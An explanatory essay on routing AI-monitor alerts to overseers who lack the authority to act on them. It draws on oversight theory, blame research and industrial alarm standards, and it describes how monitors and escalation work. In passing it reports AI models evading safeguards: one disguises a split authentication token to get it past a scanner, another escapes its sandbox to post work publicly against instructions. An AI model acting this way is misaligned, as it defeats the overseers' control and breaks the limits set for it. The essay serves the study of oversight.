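# Whether human overseers of AI systems should see monitor alerts they lack authority to act on

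## What it means to see an alert without authority to act

AI companies run automated monitors that alert someone when an AI system, or a person using it, may be doing something unsafe. The person who reads the alert may not have the authority to stop the system. Suppose a safety reviewer gets an alert about an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own by running code and using other software. The agent is working inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and has just tried to reach the internet, which its instructions forbid. The reviewer can read every step in the log, but only the research team that started the run may halt it, and the company's rules set no deadline for the team to answer her. She posts a note in the team's channel. Forty minutes later the agent is still running, and the company's records show when she opened the alert.

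It is unclear whether the company made anyone safer by sending her that alert, or whether it should have kept the alert from her.

### Monitors, alerts and overseers

A *monitor* is an automated program that checks an AI system's actions or its users' requests for signs of unsafe behaviour. Companies run monitors partly because tests before release miss some of that behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor before letting staff use the model again. Anthropic, writing about its own cybersecurity incidents, also admitted that its auditing before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment (behaviour its makers did not intend).

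OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or piece of a word) it produces. When a detector finds something, it passes the case to slower, more expensive automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. People become involved only after this automated investigation.

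The full sequence of steps matters to a reviewer because single steps can look harmless. In one case from OpenAI's post on long-horizon models, a scanner stopped a model from using an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner could not find the complete token in one place.

A *monitor alert* is the message this process produces. It must at least identify the session and the behaviour that triggered it. It may also include a severity level, an excerpt from the log, the monitor's grounds for flagging the behaviour, and a deadline. An alert means only that something *may* be wrong, and somebody has to judge whether it is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, treats this judgement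 as a signal detection task in which a person gathers clues until the evidence justifies stepping in.

An *overseer* is a person whose job includes watching an AI system or the alerts about it. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically specialists in the field where the AI system works, or people trained to spot AI failures. An alert might go to the engineer on call, a safety reviewer, an employee of the customer who runs the system, a board member (as a line in a summary), or an outside evaluator. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run their own monitors, which should flag any breach of the test's scope to a human and end the test.

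The European Union's AI Act uses a narrower idea of who counts as an overseer. According to a legal talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and who can intervene, for instance by stopping the system. By that standard the evening reviewer would hardly count as an overseer, though her job is to watch alerts.

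### The parts of authority

Authority over an AI system can be divided among several people. One person may be allowed to stop a run, another to change the system by retraining it, correcting its output or narrowing what it can access, and a third to report the matter outside the company, to the police, a regulator or the victim. Anyone who may do one of these things without asking someone else has *decision rights* over it. An *escalation right* is the weaker authority to bring an alert to someone with decision rights and get an answer. An overseer who may only advise has less authority still, because nobody has to reply to her.

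People described as having "no authority" usually lack some of these powers and hold others. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that searches head scans for bleeding. A radiologist who spots a wrong result can override it and rewrite that patient's report. The clinical lead decides whether to suspend the tool for a whole class of cases, and a governance committee decides whether to limit it to certain patient groups. A radiologist who sees the same mistake ten times can therefore correct all ten reports but cannot suspend or restrict the tool that keeps making it.

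Researchers disagree somewhat about where advice ends and action begins. Gaube and colleagues count flagging a case and escalating a decision as interventions, alongside halting a process, so by their list the reviewer who posted a note in the channel has intervened. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control from oversight more sharply. They define control, in a phrase from the management literature, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight can consist of watching and reviewing what others do, and it prevents a harm only when it leads someone to exercise control. By this account, the reviewer has prevented nothing unless someone who can stop the run reads her note and acts on it. The stricter account seems more useful for alerts, since a note that nobody has to answer does not by itself change the run.

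Even people at the top of a company can see alerts they are unable to act on. Manheim and Homewood cite work on boards of directors that concluded a board cannot control, monitor and oversee a company all at once. A director who reads a summary of alerts may have no practical way to affect tonight's run, despite having great power over next year's safety budget.

Permission also differs from the means to use it. A reviewer may have the company's permission to halt a run but no login for the machines it runs on, or the reverse. Gaube and colleagues list authority alongside skill, willingness and coordination with coworkers as factors that make an overseer able to act, so a person with every permission can still fail to act.

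A *view-only alert* is one that reaches a person who has no decision rights over what it concerns. That person may still have an escalation right, and whether they do matters a good deal.

### Four arrangements

Combining sight of an alert with these rights gives four arrangements worth comparing.

Some overseers both see an alert and decide whether to act on it. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own wording leaves it to people, who can fail to act.

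Decision rights can also apply after a system has stopped. In OpenAI's arrangement for its long-running model, the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who examines it and may let the work continue. Anthropic's real-time classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into allowed and suspect, blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a human. That person can still decide whether to run the task again, what to repair and whom to tell.

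An overseer who lacks authority to act on an alert may still be allowed to escalate it. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, a front-line overseer who finds a risk she cannot deal with flags it to people who can, such as the system's developers. This gives her a right to escalate only if the developers have to respond.

The closest documented case of an overseer who can see a problem but lacks authority to act on it involves test results rather than live alerts. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework that would require CAISI, the United States government's centre for testing AI models, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release even if it found problems, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

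An overseer may not see an alert at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an accidental case, involving traffic from roughly 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms. Until April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging. According to the company's report, flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A company could also withhold alerts on purpose from people who could not act on them, and one side of the dispute argues that it should.

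### The two claims in dispute

One side argues that people without authority to act on alerts should still see them because they may notice mistakes made by those who have it. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use longer than they should have been. A second reader without authority might have objected, though perhaps no one would have listened.

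A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the United States House of Representatives, provides weaker support for sharing alerts widely than it appears to. According to the letter, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic says it had monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time and had generally reviewed just a sample of transcripts afterwards. When no monitor raises an alert, there is nothing to share, so the episode supports more monitoring but provides little evidence about how widely to share the results.

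The opposing claim is that seeing alerts without the power to act on them produces blame, strain and noise. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", and of overseers who become scapegoats for failures that belong to designers or organisations. Such overseers have *responsibility without control*, meaning they must answer for outcomes they had no power to change. They may also feel strain as they watch the run continue. The person who does have authority faces more noise, since every extra reader of the alerts can send her another message. Anthropic's account of its training environments suggests that attention is already scarce, because each flagged environment needed a human ruling, and by spring 2026 faults were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them.

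Showing alerts to more people may also make everyone less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI hiring tool, they noticed a risk that responsibility would spread across two official overseers, with neither clearly holding it. They identified this risk by filling in a template rather than watching people work, so it is a reason to look for the effect but doesn't show how large it is.

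Both claims can be true of the same alert. Five outcomes would help to tell which of them weighs more in a given arrangement.

| Outcome | Would favour showing the alert | Would favour withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Harms caught | Readers without decision rights spot real problems that deciders missed, and someone then acts | Readers add nothing that deciders had not already found |
| Response time | Deciders act sooner because a reader presses them | Deciders lose time reading comments or waiting for them |
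| Errors by the decider | Fewer missed problems and fewer needless stops | More of either, through bad advice or because each person relies on the other |
| Harm to the recipient | No more strain than the job brings anyway | Distress, overload, or neglect of the reader's own work |
| Who pays afterwards | Blame and costs fall on those who could have acted | They fall on a reader who could not |

Harms caught is arguably the most important measure, and Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. The number of alerts people open is a poor substitute. Evaluations should also count needless stops, and OpenAI says it has kept tuning its session monitor to interrupt less without weakening the protection. The measures Langer and colleagues list, such as errors detected, outputs overridden and protocols followed, cover the first three rows fairly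 well. The last two rows concern what happens to the overseer, so measuring them requires studies of the people who receive alerts.

### Why the evidence comes from cockpits and hospitals

Published comparisons of AI overseers with and without decision rights are scarce, but aviation and medicine have a longer record. Pilots are expected to follow a cockpit collision warning, which air traffic controllers on the ground may or may not see. A hospital can run a fair experiment by randomly choosing whether to send a warning about a patient to staff with or without authority to order treatment. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many of the "new" problems in overseeing AI "are not so new at all". That is plausible for problems that stem from human attention or fear of blame.

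One weakness of the comparison is speed. Manheim and Homewood point out that some systems, such as a car's fuel injection, run too fast for a person to step in at all. AI agents vary in speed. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a concern, and the teams then have 30 minutes to judge it, so an hour could pass before a pause. One OpenAI model took about an hour to find a hole in its sandbox, which it used to post its work to a public website despite instructions to post only to an internal channel.

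The volume is also much larger. OpenAI's detectors run on every token, and Anthropic notes that evaluators repeat cybersecurity tests many thousands of times. No human reads all of that, so a program selects everything an overseer sees.

That program is increasingly an AI model itself, which has no close parallel in the older fields. A cockpit collision warning follows from the positions and speeds of two aircraft. An AI monitor has to interpret what another AI system is trying to do, and that system, unlike an aircraft, may adapt to avoid setting off the alarm, as OpenAI's model did when it got its password past the scanner. Before using its classifier in training environments, Anthropic had to modify it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Findings from aviation and medicine should therefore apply best to the person reading the alert, and least well to how much time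 she has or how far she can trust what the monitor flags.

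## Theoretical arguments for and against showing such alerts

Philosophers, lawyers and regulators have asked what value an alert's information has for someone who cannot act on it, and whether knowing it makes that person accountable for what happens next.

### The four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

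- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or to its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- *Self-control*: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

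By this definition, an overseer is effective only if she meets all four conditions. The first three are enough for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They warn against reading this as a definition of legal responsibility.

The alert about an agent trying to get out of its sandbox improves the safety reviewer's epistemic access, since she now knows about a risk she had not noticed, but it does not change her causal power. Sterz and colleagues rule out this position, calling someone in it a "mere observer" who could watch a risk come true but do nothing to reduce it.

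A view-only alert therefore cannot by itself make someone an effective overseer. The person who receives it is also not morally responsible for the harm, because she lacks one of the three things responsibility requires. A company would be morally wrong to blame her for reading the alert and failing to stop the run.

The theory is less decisive about whether to show the reviewer the alert, because it applies the conditions for effective oversight to one person at a time. The reviewer may have the knowledge while the research team has the power to act. Neither is then effective alone, but they might be together if the knowledge reached the team. Sterz and colleagues let several people share responsibility when each of them meets the conditions. They leave out group responsibility for simplicity, though they think their definition could accommodate it. The value of a view-only alert therefore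 depends largely on how well the person who reads it can communicate with the person who decides.

### Whether a right to escalate counts as power

A right to escalate would connect overseers who can only read alerts with people who can act on them. Sterz and colleagues come close to discussing this when they compare two workplaces. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can override or disregard a recommendation and then forward the problem to the tool's supplier. The example doesn't quite settle whether escalation alone is enough, because the admissions overseer can also correct the individual decision, which someone who can only forward problems cannot do.

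They also exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. Their examples include a stop button that does not work and a workplace where people ignore the overseer's actions by default. An escalation inbox that nobody reads would also be a pseudo-option.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more exact test from the mathematics of computation. They model an AI system with human involvement as an oracle machine, a program that can pause and query an outside source, in this case a person. A question is a *real query* only if the computation can branch at that point and the branches lead to more than one possible output. If a setup has no real queries and the person can at most stop the machine, they call her role *trivial monitoring*.

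This test can also cover escalation if the AI system, the decider and the company's procedures together count as the machine, and the reader's message counts as the answer. Chiodo and colleagues do not count an emergency stop as a different output, but the extended test must, because a stop is often what the reader of an alert wants. An escalation right is then real if some message the reader could send would lead to a stop, a change or an outside report that would not otherwise have happened.

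That standard is easy to meet, because a decider who gave way to one escalation in a thousand would meet it. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, which suggests asking how often and how quickly a justified escalation changes the decision. They point out that a person can lose causal power when the chance to intervene lasts only a moment. If a research team answers every escalation the next morning, the reviewer has no power over a run that finishes tonight, though she may have some over a run next week.

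A company could strengthen the connection by deciding in advance what an escalation does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for an agent and its principal, the person it works for. Before the agent starts, the principal writes down the rules, constraints and values it must follow and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back to a human. The same idea could apply to a reader who sees alerts and a decider who has the authority to act on them. For example, a rule might pause a run whenever the reader objects and the decider has not replied within ten minutes. The reader would then have real causal power, though she still could not end the run on her own judgement.

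An escalation right therefore does count as causal power, in proportion to how often and how quickly it changes what the decider does.

### Blame and the moral crumple zone

Sterz and colleagues describe when people are responsible, while Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, looks at whom the public and the press actually blame after an accident. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, a person working with it can absorb the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology at that person's expense. She calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The arrangement may be deliberate or accidental.

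One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. For weeks, the plant's managers had tolerated the clogging that set off the accident, but less than two weeks after it, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

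The operators at Three Mile Island had controls but poor information, whereas someone who receives a view-only alert has information but no controls. Elish's concept of the "moral crumple zone" covers both, since it concerns any mismatch between a person's control and the responsibility others assign to her. The alert's reader is easier to blame than the operators were in one respect, because the company's records show that she knew about the problem. But she also has a stronger defense, because she had no means of acting on it. Elish selected famous accidents that illustrate the pattern, so her cases establish that it occurs but not how often.

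More recently, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same worry to AI. It discusses a reviewer who goes through three hundred of an AI agent's proposals a day, and argues that the organisation running the agent remains accountable despite her approvals. A company that relies on her to catch its errors has designed "for blame rather than for control", and should instead fix the earlier step at which the error entered. The argument applies more strongly to overseers who lack authority to act on alerts, since this reviewer has the formal power to reject proposals.

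Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They defend *strict moral answerability*, under which a person who had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against a harm owes others an explanation for it, even if she was not at fault. The manager who decided who receives which alert and by when had such an opportunity, but the reviewer who merely received the alert did not. On this view, the manager should be asked to explain an accident, whatever the reviewer's records show.

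Overseers' own sense of responsibility may follow their power more closely than public blame does. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people watch ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into difficulty. Each video ended with six possible actions, and a simulated AI assistant greyed out none, two, four or five of them, depending on the participant's group. The last drone crashed whatever the participant did. People with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The single-action group did not hold the drone's developer more responsible to compensate.

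Even a single button gives more control than a view-only reader has, and the participants were novices with nothing at stake. Still, the result suggests that a narrow choice can preserve a sense of responsibility if it is real, which favours giving readers a right to escalate. Faas and colleagues also worry that an overseer without meaningful choices could become a scapegoat. She might feel little responsibility before something goes wrong, then receive a great deal of blame.

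### The assumption that overseers have authority

The case for sending alerts only to people with the authority to act on them assumes that those people can use the alerts. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives reasons to doubt this in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). The paper lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that the Supervisor considers flawed.

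Two of the assumptions are about the technology. People assume that systems will run only under the conditions their designers expected, and that systems will hand control to a human in unusual cases. Seven are about how people and systems work together. People assume that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a decision is not automated if a human supervises it, and that a human and a machine do better together. They also assume that operators have the authority to decide, that operators have the tools to override the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The last three are that operators know what to do, can do it, and have appropriate intentions.

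The Supervisor's main point about authority is that operators with formal permission may not feel free to use it. They may fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or think themselves unqualified to disagree. In Poland's employment service, for example, an algorithm sorted job seekers from 2014 to 2019 into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

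The Supervisor's other example is closer to a view-only alert. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in England, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group whose members could know about a problem but had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Ofqual's advisers illustrate that knowledge may achieve little without power. But the Polish advisers had formal power and often could not use it, even though their role would seem to satisfy a rule like the EU AI Act's that overseers must have authority. If only official deciders see alerts, they could also fail to act, and nobody who might have complained about their inaction would know of it.

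### The case for showing the alert

An overseer who lacks the authority to act on an alert may still notice something that the person with authority missed. Safety-critical organisations often use the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person checks an important decision. The European Union's TechDispatch distinguishes two versions. In the sequential version, the second person reviews the first person's decision, which suits cases where there is time to deliberate. In the parallel version, both people judge the case independently at the same time, which helps to keep one person's judgement from influencing the other's.

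However, the principle normally gives the second person some power to confirm or challenge the decision. A view-only reader has at most the power to object. The argument therefore supports showing her the alert and giving her the right to escalate it, but gives little support to showing her the alert alone.

An overseer who cannot act on an alert may also be useful as a witness. A warning is harder to suppress when several people have read it, particularly if they do not all report to the same manager. After the accident at Three Mile Island, according to Elish, the plant's managers and the nuclear regulator concealed the extent of the damage from the public for days and weeks. That might have been difficult if more people outside the chain of command had known. This is the best argument for view-only alerts, because the benefit does not require the overseer to have any power over the run.

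People who see alerts they cannot act on can serve as witnesses only if they are free to speak. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review Ofqual's algorithm, it met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. A company could similarly show alerts to many employees and forbid them all to discuss what they saw. Being watched can also make decision-makers defensive. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who must explain their decisions will often pay closer attention, but warn that an overseer may leave a bad output alone if overriding it means filing a report she would struggle to justify.

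Finally, seeing alerts may help someone who cannot stop a run give better advice about the next one. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which developers and others look for patterns over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. A reviewer who has seen forty alerts about the same kind of sandbox can tell its designers where the fault probably lies. But she rarely needs to see each alert as it arrives to do this. A weekly file of alerts and the decisions made about them would work nearly as well and spare her from watching events she can't influence.

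### The case against

Showing alerts to more people may make the person with authority to act on them less attentive. *Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk in their hiring example. By the account of Sterz and colleagues, two people who each had the power, knowledge and self-control to reduce a risk were both morally responsible for it, but each may still do less because the other could act.

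Even if the decider knows that a view-only reader cannot take over, he may expect her to object if something is wrong and read her silence as agreement. It would be better to name one decider on every alert and state that silence from other readers means nothing. This would make clear who must act, but the decider might still be reassured by knowing that others are looking.

Showing such alerts also adds noise for both the reader and the decider. The Supervisor argues that if a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system allowed "an unmanaged alert burden" before they ask why the controller did not act. A company can limit the burden by allowing each reader one short, fixed-form objection per alert, or by sending readers only the severe cases. Sending only severe cases works only if the filter selects the right ones, and a reader who sees only those cannot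 notice that the monitor has labelled a serious alert as minor.

Wider distribution also makes leaks more likely. An alert about a user may contain private conversations, and an alert about a model may describe a working method of evading a safeguard, such as the split authentication token in OpenAI's account. Companies can remove names and technical details before sharing an alert, but each deletion removes some of the information that sharing was meant to provide. A redacted alert may be enough for a witness, who needs to know that a warning existed and when the decider saw it, but it will often be too little for a second reader who has to judge whether the warning was true.

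Overseers who see alerts they lack authority to act on may also be blamed for what follows. A company could try to prevent this by recording on each alert that the reader had no decision rights. That record would help in a careful inquiry, but it might not persuade everyone else. According to Elish, popular accounts of Three Mile Island continued to attribute the accident to operator error after expert reports had complicated that explanation.

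### An illustration of the trade-off

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a monitor produces 1,000 true alerts, meaning alerts about behaviour that really is unsafe, and the decider acts rightly on 80% of them. A view-only reader notices half of the 200 that the decider misses. She has an escalation right, and in 30% of the cases she notices, she persuades the decider to reconsider in time. She therefore rescues 30 alerts, and the catch rate rises to 83%:

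0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.83

More generally, if the decider's own success rate is *d*, the reader notices a share *n* of the alerts the decider misses, and she gets a share *r* of those reconsidered, the catch rate is *d* + (1 − *d*) × *n* × *r*.

Now suppose that sharing the alerts makes the decider less careful. With the same reader, a drop of 3.5 percentage points in the decider's own catch rate, *d*, from 80% to about 76.5%, would cancel the gain, because the combined rate would return to 80% (*d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.15 = 0.80). If the decider's rate fell further, the company would catch more by not sharing the alerts.

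Changing the assumptions about the reader changes how much the decider can slip before sharing does harm.

| Arrangement | Missed alerts the reader notices | Reconsideration won | Catch rate if the decider is unaffected | Decider's own rate at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation right, as above | 50% | 30% | 83.0% | 76.5% |
| Stronger escalation right | 50% | 60% | 86.0% | 71.4% |
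| Reader shares many of the decider's blind spots | 20% | 30% | 81.2% | 78.7% |
| No escalation right | 50% | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

If the reader has no right to escalate, showing them alerts does not raise the catch rate, however observant they are, and the rate falls if the decider becomes less careful. In practice, the chance of reconsideration may be slightly above zero, because an informal note will occasionally change someone's mind. The calculation also omits the reader's value as a witness, which does not depend on changing the decision.

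False alerts reduce the benefit of showing such alerts. If the monitor also produces 4,000 false alerts, and the reader wrongly objects to the decider's dismissal of 5% of them, she sends 200 mistaken objections along with her 100 correct ones. A decider who finds that two objections in three are wrong may start to discount them all. If the share that wins reconsideration fell from 30% to 10%, the gain would shrink from three percentage points to one.

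The most doubtful number is probably the 50%. A company might estimate it by testing the reader on a sample of alerts and finding that she recognises half of the true ones. Using that figure for the alerts the decider missed assumes that she is just as likely to notice those as the ones the decider caught. Often she is less likely to, because some alerts are hard for everyone and both people may rely on the same misleading severity label. In the table, a reader who notices only 20% of the missed alerts adds 1.2 percentage points, and a decline of about 1.3 points in the decider's performance cancels that gain.

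Two studies that the Supervisor cites suggest how such overlap could arise. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. A second radiologist using the same tool would probably err in the same direction. In the other, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran field experiments on hiring and lending with 1,400 professionals, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Two employees who know that a pause would delay a product launch might also dismiss the same alert. If the reader recorded her judgement before seeing the decider's, that would remove one source of overlap, but both people would still depend on the same monitor and usually on the same employer.

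## Engineering standards: who should receive an alarm

Engineers who run refineries, chemical plants and pipelines have argued for decades about what should set off an alarm and who should hear it. Their professional bodies have written the answers into standards, which come closer than the moral theory does to settling where a company should send an alert.

### An alarm needs someone who can respond

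The best-known standard is ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, a professional body for control engineers. The International Electrotechnical Commission adapted it as IEC 62682. *When is an alarm not an alarm*, an article by the engineering consultancy exida, quotes the two standards' shared definition of an alarm: an "audible and/or visible means of indicating to the operator" a malfunction or other abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". The operator is the person at the control desk who runs the process.

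*Alarm Management*, by the consultancy exida, goes through this definition phrase by phrase. A signal meant to inform an engineer, technician or manager is not an alarm, and neither is a signal with no defined response.

A third body, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), publishes a widely used guide, EEMUA 191. EEMUA describes alarms more loosely, as warnings of situations that need operators' attention. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) combines the ISA and EEMUA texts, defining an alarm as a signal of "a problem requiring operator action". Someone who can only watch may be able to attend to an alarm but cannot take the action this definition requires.

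Whether a signal is an alarm therefore depends on who receives it. The alert about the agent trying to leave its sandbox can be an alarm for the research team, which is allowed to halt the run, but not for the safety reviewer. Engineers would put the reviewer's copy in a log or on a status display. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) similarly separates the alarm system's primary function, which is to notify operators and support their response, from the event log, an additional function whose data other systems can use.

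Engineers object to sending the reviewer a monitor alert as an alarm, but the standards do not forbid showing it to her in another form. ISA calls a notification an "alert" if it reports an abnormal condition that needs assessment or action but does not qualify as an alarm, and a "notice" if it needs no timely response. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) applies both categories to people other than the operator. A monitor alert sent to the reviewer would be an alert in ISA's sense if the company wants her assessment, and a notice if it only wants her to know about it.

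American pipeline law suggests that a right to escalate can be enough to make someone a proper recipient of an alarm. *Control Room Management / Human Factors*, a rule printed in the Federal Register, defines an alarm as an indication to the "controller", the qualified person who monitors the pipeline remotely. In guidance on that rule, the federal pipeline safety agency, PHMSA (2018), counts someone as a controller if she is responsible for monitoring the system and contacts others to start corrective action, for example by directing a technician to a valve. But the technician is expected to go, whereas the research team has no duty even to answer the reviewer's note.

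### The floods behind the rule

Engineers adopted these definitions after accidents in which operators received far more alarms than they could handle. In July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, alarms then arrived every two or three seconds for several hours, and the operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel. The vessel overfilled, which led to an explosion. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms.

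An *alarm flood* is a rate of alarms too high for an operator to manage. IChemE gives the example of more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The rate at Milford Haven in those last minutes was about 25 times that.

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the explosion and later contributed to EEMUA's guide, first published in 1999. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. exida attributes part of the overload to plants that use the alarm display for everything an operator might need to know.

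Alarm floods still happen. *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* describes 3,712 alarms in nearly 12 hours at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, before a fire that killed two employees. That averages about 52 alarms every ten minutes, shared among several operators. The board, which investigates chemical accidents in the United States, concluded that the excess alarms contributed to delays and errors.

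These accidents are good evidence against overloading the people who can act on alarms, but much weaker evidence against copying alarms to people who can't. An extra screen in another building would not have made the Milford Haven accident worse unless the person watching it had repeatedly phoned the control room. The investigators also studied plants that had already failed, without comparing them with similar plants that used alarms differently.

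IEC fairly describes its standards as expressing "an international consensus of opinion". They show what experienced engineers have agreed to do and why, but not how many accidents the practice prevents. Some of the practice is still changing. After the Toledo fire, CSB asked ISA to add performance targets for individual alarm floods to its standard, and *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (CSB, 2025) records that ISA intends to do so.

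### Routing an alert step by step

IEC's standard has clauses on priorities, response procedures, allowable response times and records. These clauses, together with the way software companies page their engineers, suggest a six-step procedure for routing monitor alerts.

The company first sets each alert's severity. Industrial plants do this before any alarm sounds, in a review called rationalisation. According to ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2015), the reviewers identify the consequence of each problem, the operator's action and the alarm's priority. An AI company could do the same for each kind of alert, ranking an attempt to leave a sandbox above a failed login because the harm is greater and there may be less time to prevent it.

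Next it lists the permitted responses, such as pausing the run, cutting off network access or letting the run continue. A fire at the Toledo refinery shows why this list matters. A high-pressure alarm on one tower stayed active for roughly eight hours, but staff had no effective guidance on when to shut the tower down. The refinery's new owner later wrote a procedure that gives this guidance. The CSB concluded that the procedure would have led staff to shut the tower down or put it into a safe holding mode before noon on the day of the fire, which started at 6:46 p.m.

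Someone must also be responsible for the alert and have the authority to carry out the listed responses. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *New Control Room Management Regulations Require Structured Management Approach* (2010) explains that American pipeline companies must define a controller's responsibilities and authority even for emergencies that someone else detects first. *Applying alarm management*, by Fitzpatrick, Metzger and colleagues, notes that a central control room is not always the right place to send an alarm, since operators may be walking around the plant or working off site.

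Formal authority may also not be enough. At Toledo, written policy gave every employee the right and responsibility to stop unsafe work. On the morning of the fire, a pressure-relief valve (PSV) was battering the pipework, and an operator outside radioed, "I really need somebody to ok me to block that PSV in." About 25 minutes after the operator's calls, part of the piping broke off. The CSB advises companies to tell employees that they are *expected* to stop unsafe work. It also warns against relying on this alone, because it requires one person under stress to contradict a group.

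The fourth step is an acknowledgement timer, which runs until the owner confirms that she has the alert. The time allowed should depend on how soon the harm could happen. Suppose an agent could finish copying private data 20 minutes after an alert, and that judging the alert takes eight minutes and halting the agent takes two. Somebody must then acknowledge it within ten minutes. If the company wants to try two people in turn, each gets five:

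(20 − 8 − 2) / 2 = 5

By this calculation, the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its teams to assess an alert would be too long for such an agent. A view-only reader's acknowledgement should never stop the timer, because the alert could then appear to be being handled when nobody with authority to act had seen it.

If the timer runs out, the system escalates the alert to someone else with the same decision rights. In the 2012 edition of its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, since replaced, the American standards agency NIST suggested that people escalate in a similar way, by trying the first contact again, waiting perhaps 15 minutes, then going to a manager, and continuing upwards until somebody responds. For a fast AI agent, the chain should probably end in an automatic pause, even though this will sometimes stop the agent needlessly when people are asleep.

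Finally, the company records who received the alert, what each person was allowed to do, what they decided and when. The record is useful only if someone studies it. According to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, the Toledo refinery now logs each time a control desk receives more than a set number of alarms in ten minutes. Staff review every entry and choose a remedy before closing it.

### On-call engineers and security analysts

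Software companies that keep an engineer on call follow nearly the same rule as refineries. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) separates alerts that need immediate human action from tickets that can wait and logs that people read only when investigating something. The engineer who gets the alert can usually restart the service or undo the latest change. If she does not respond within a few minutes, the alert goes to a second engineer with the same authority.

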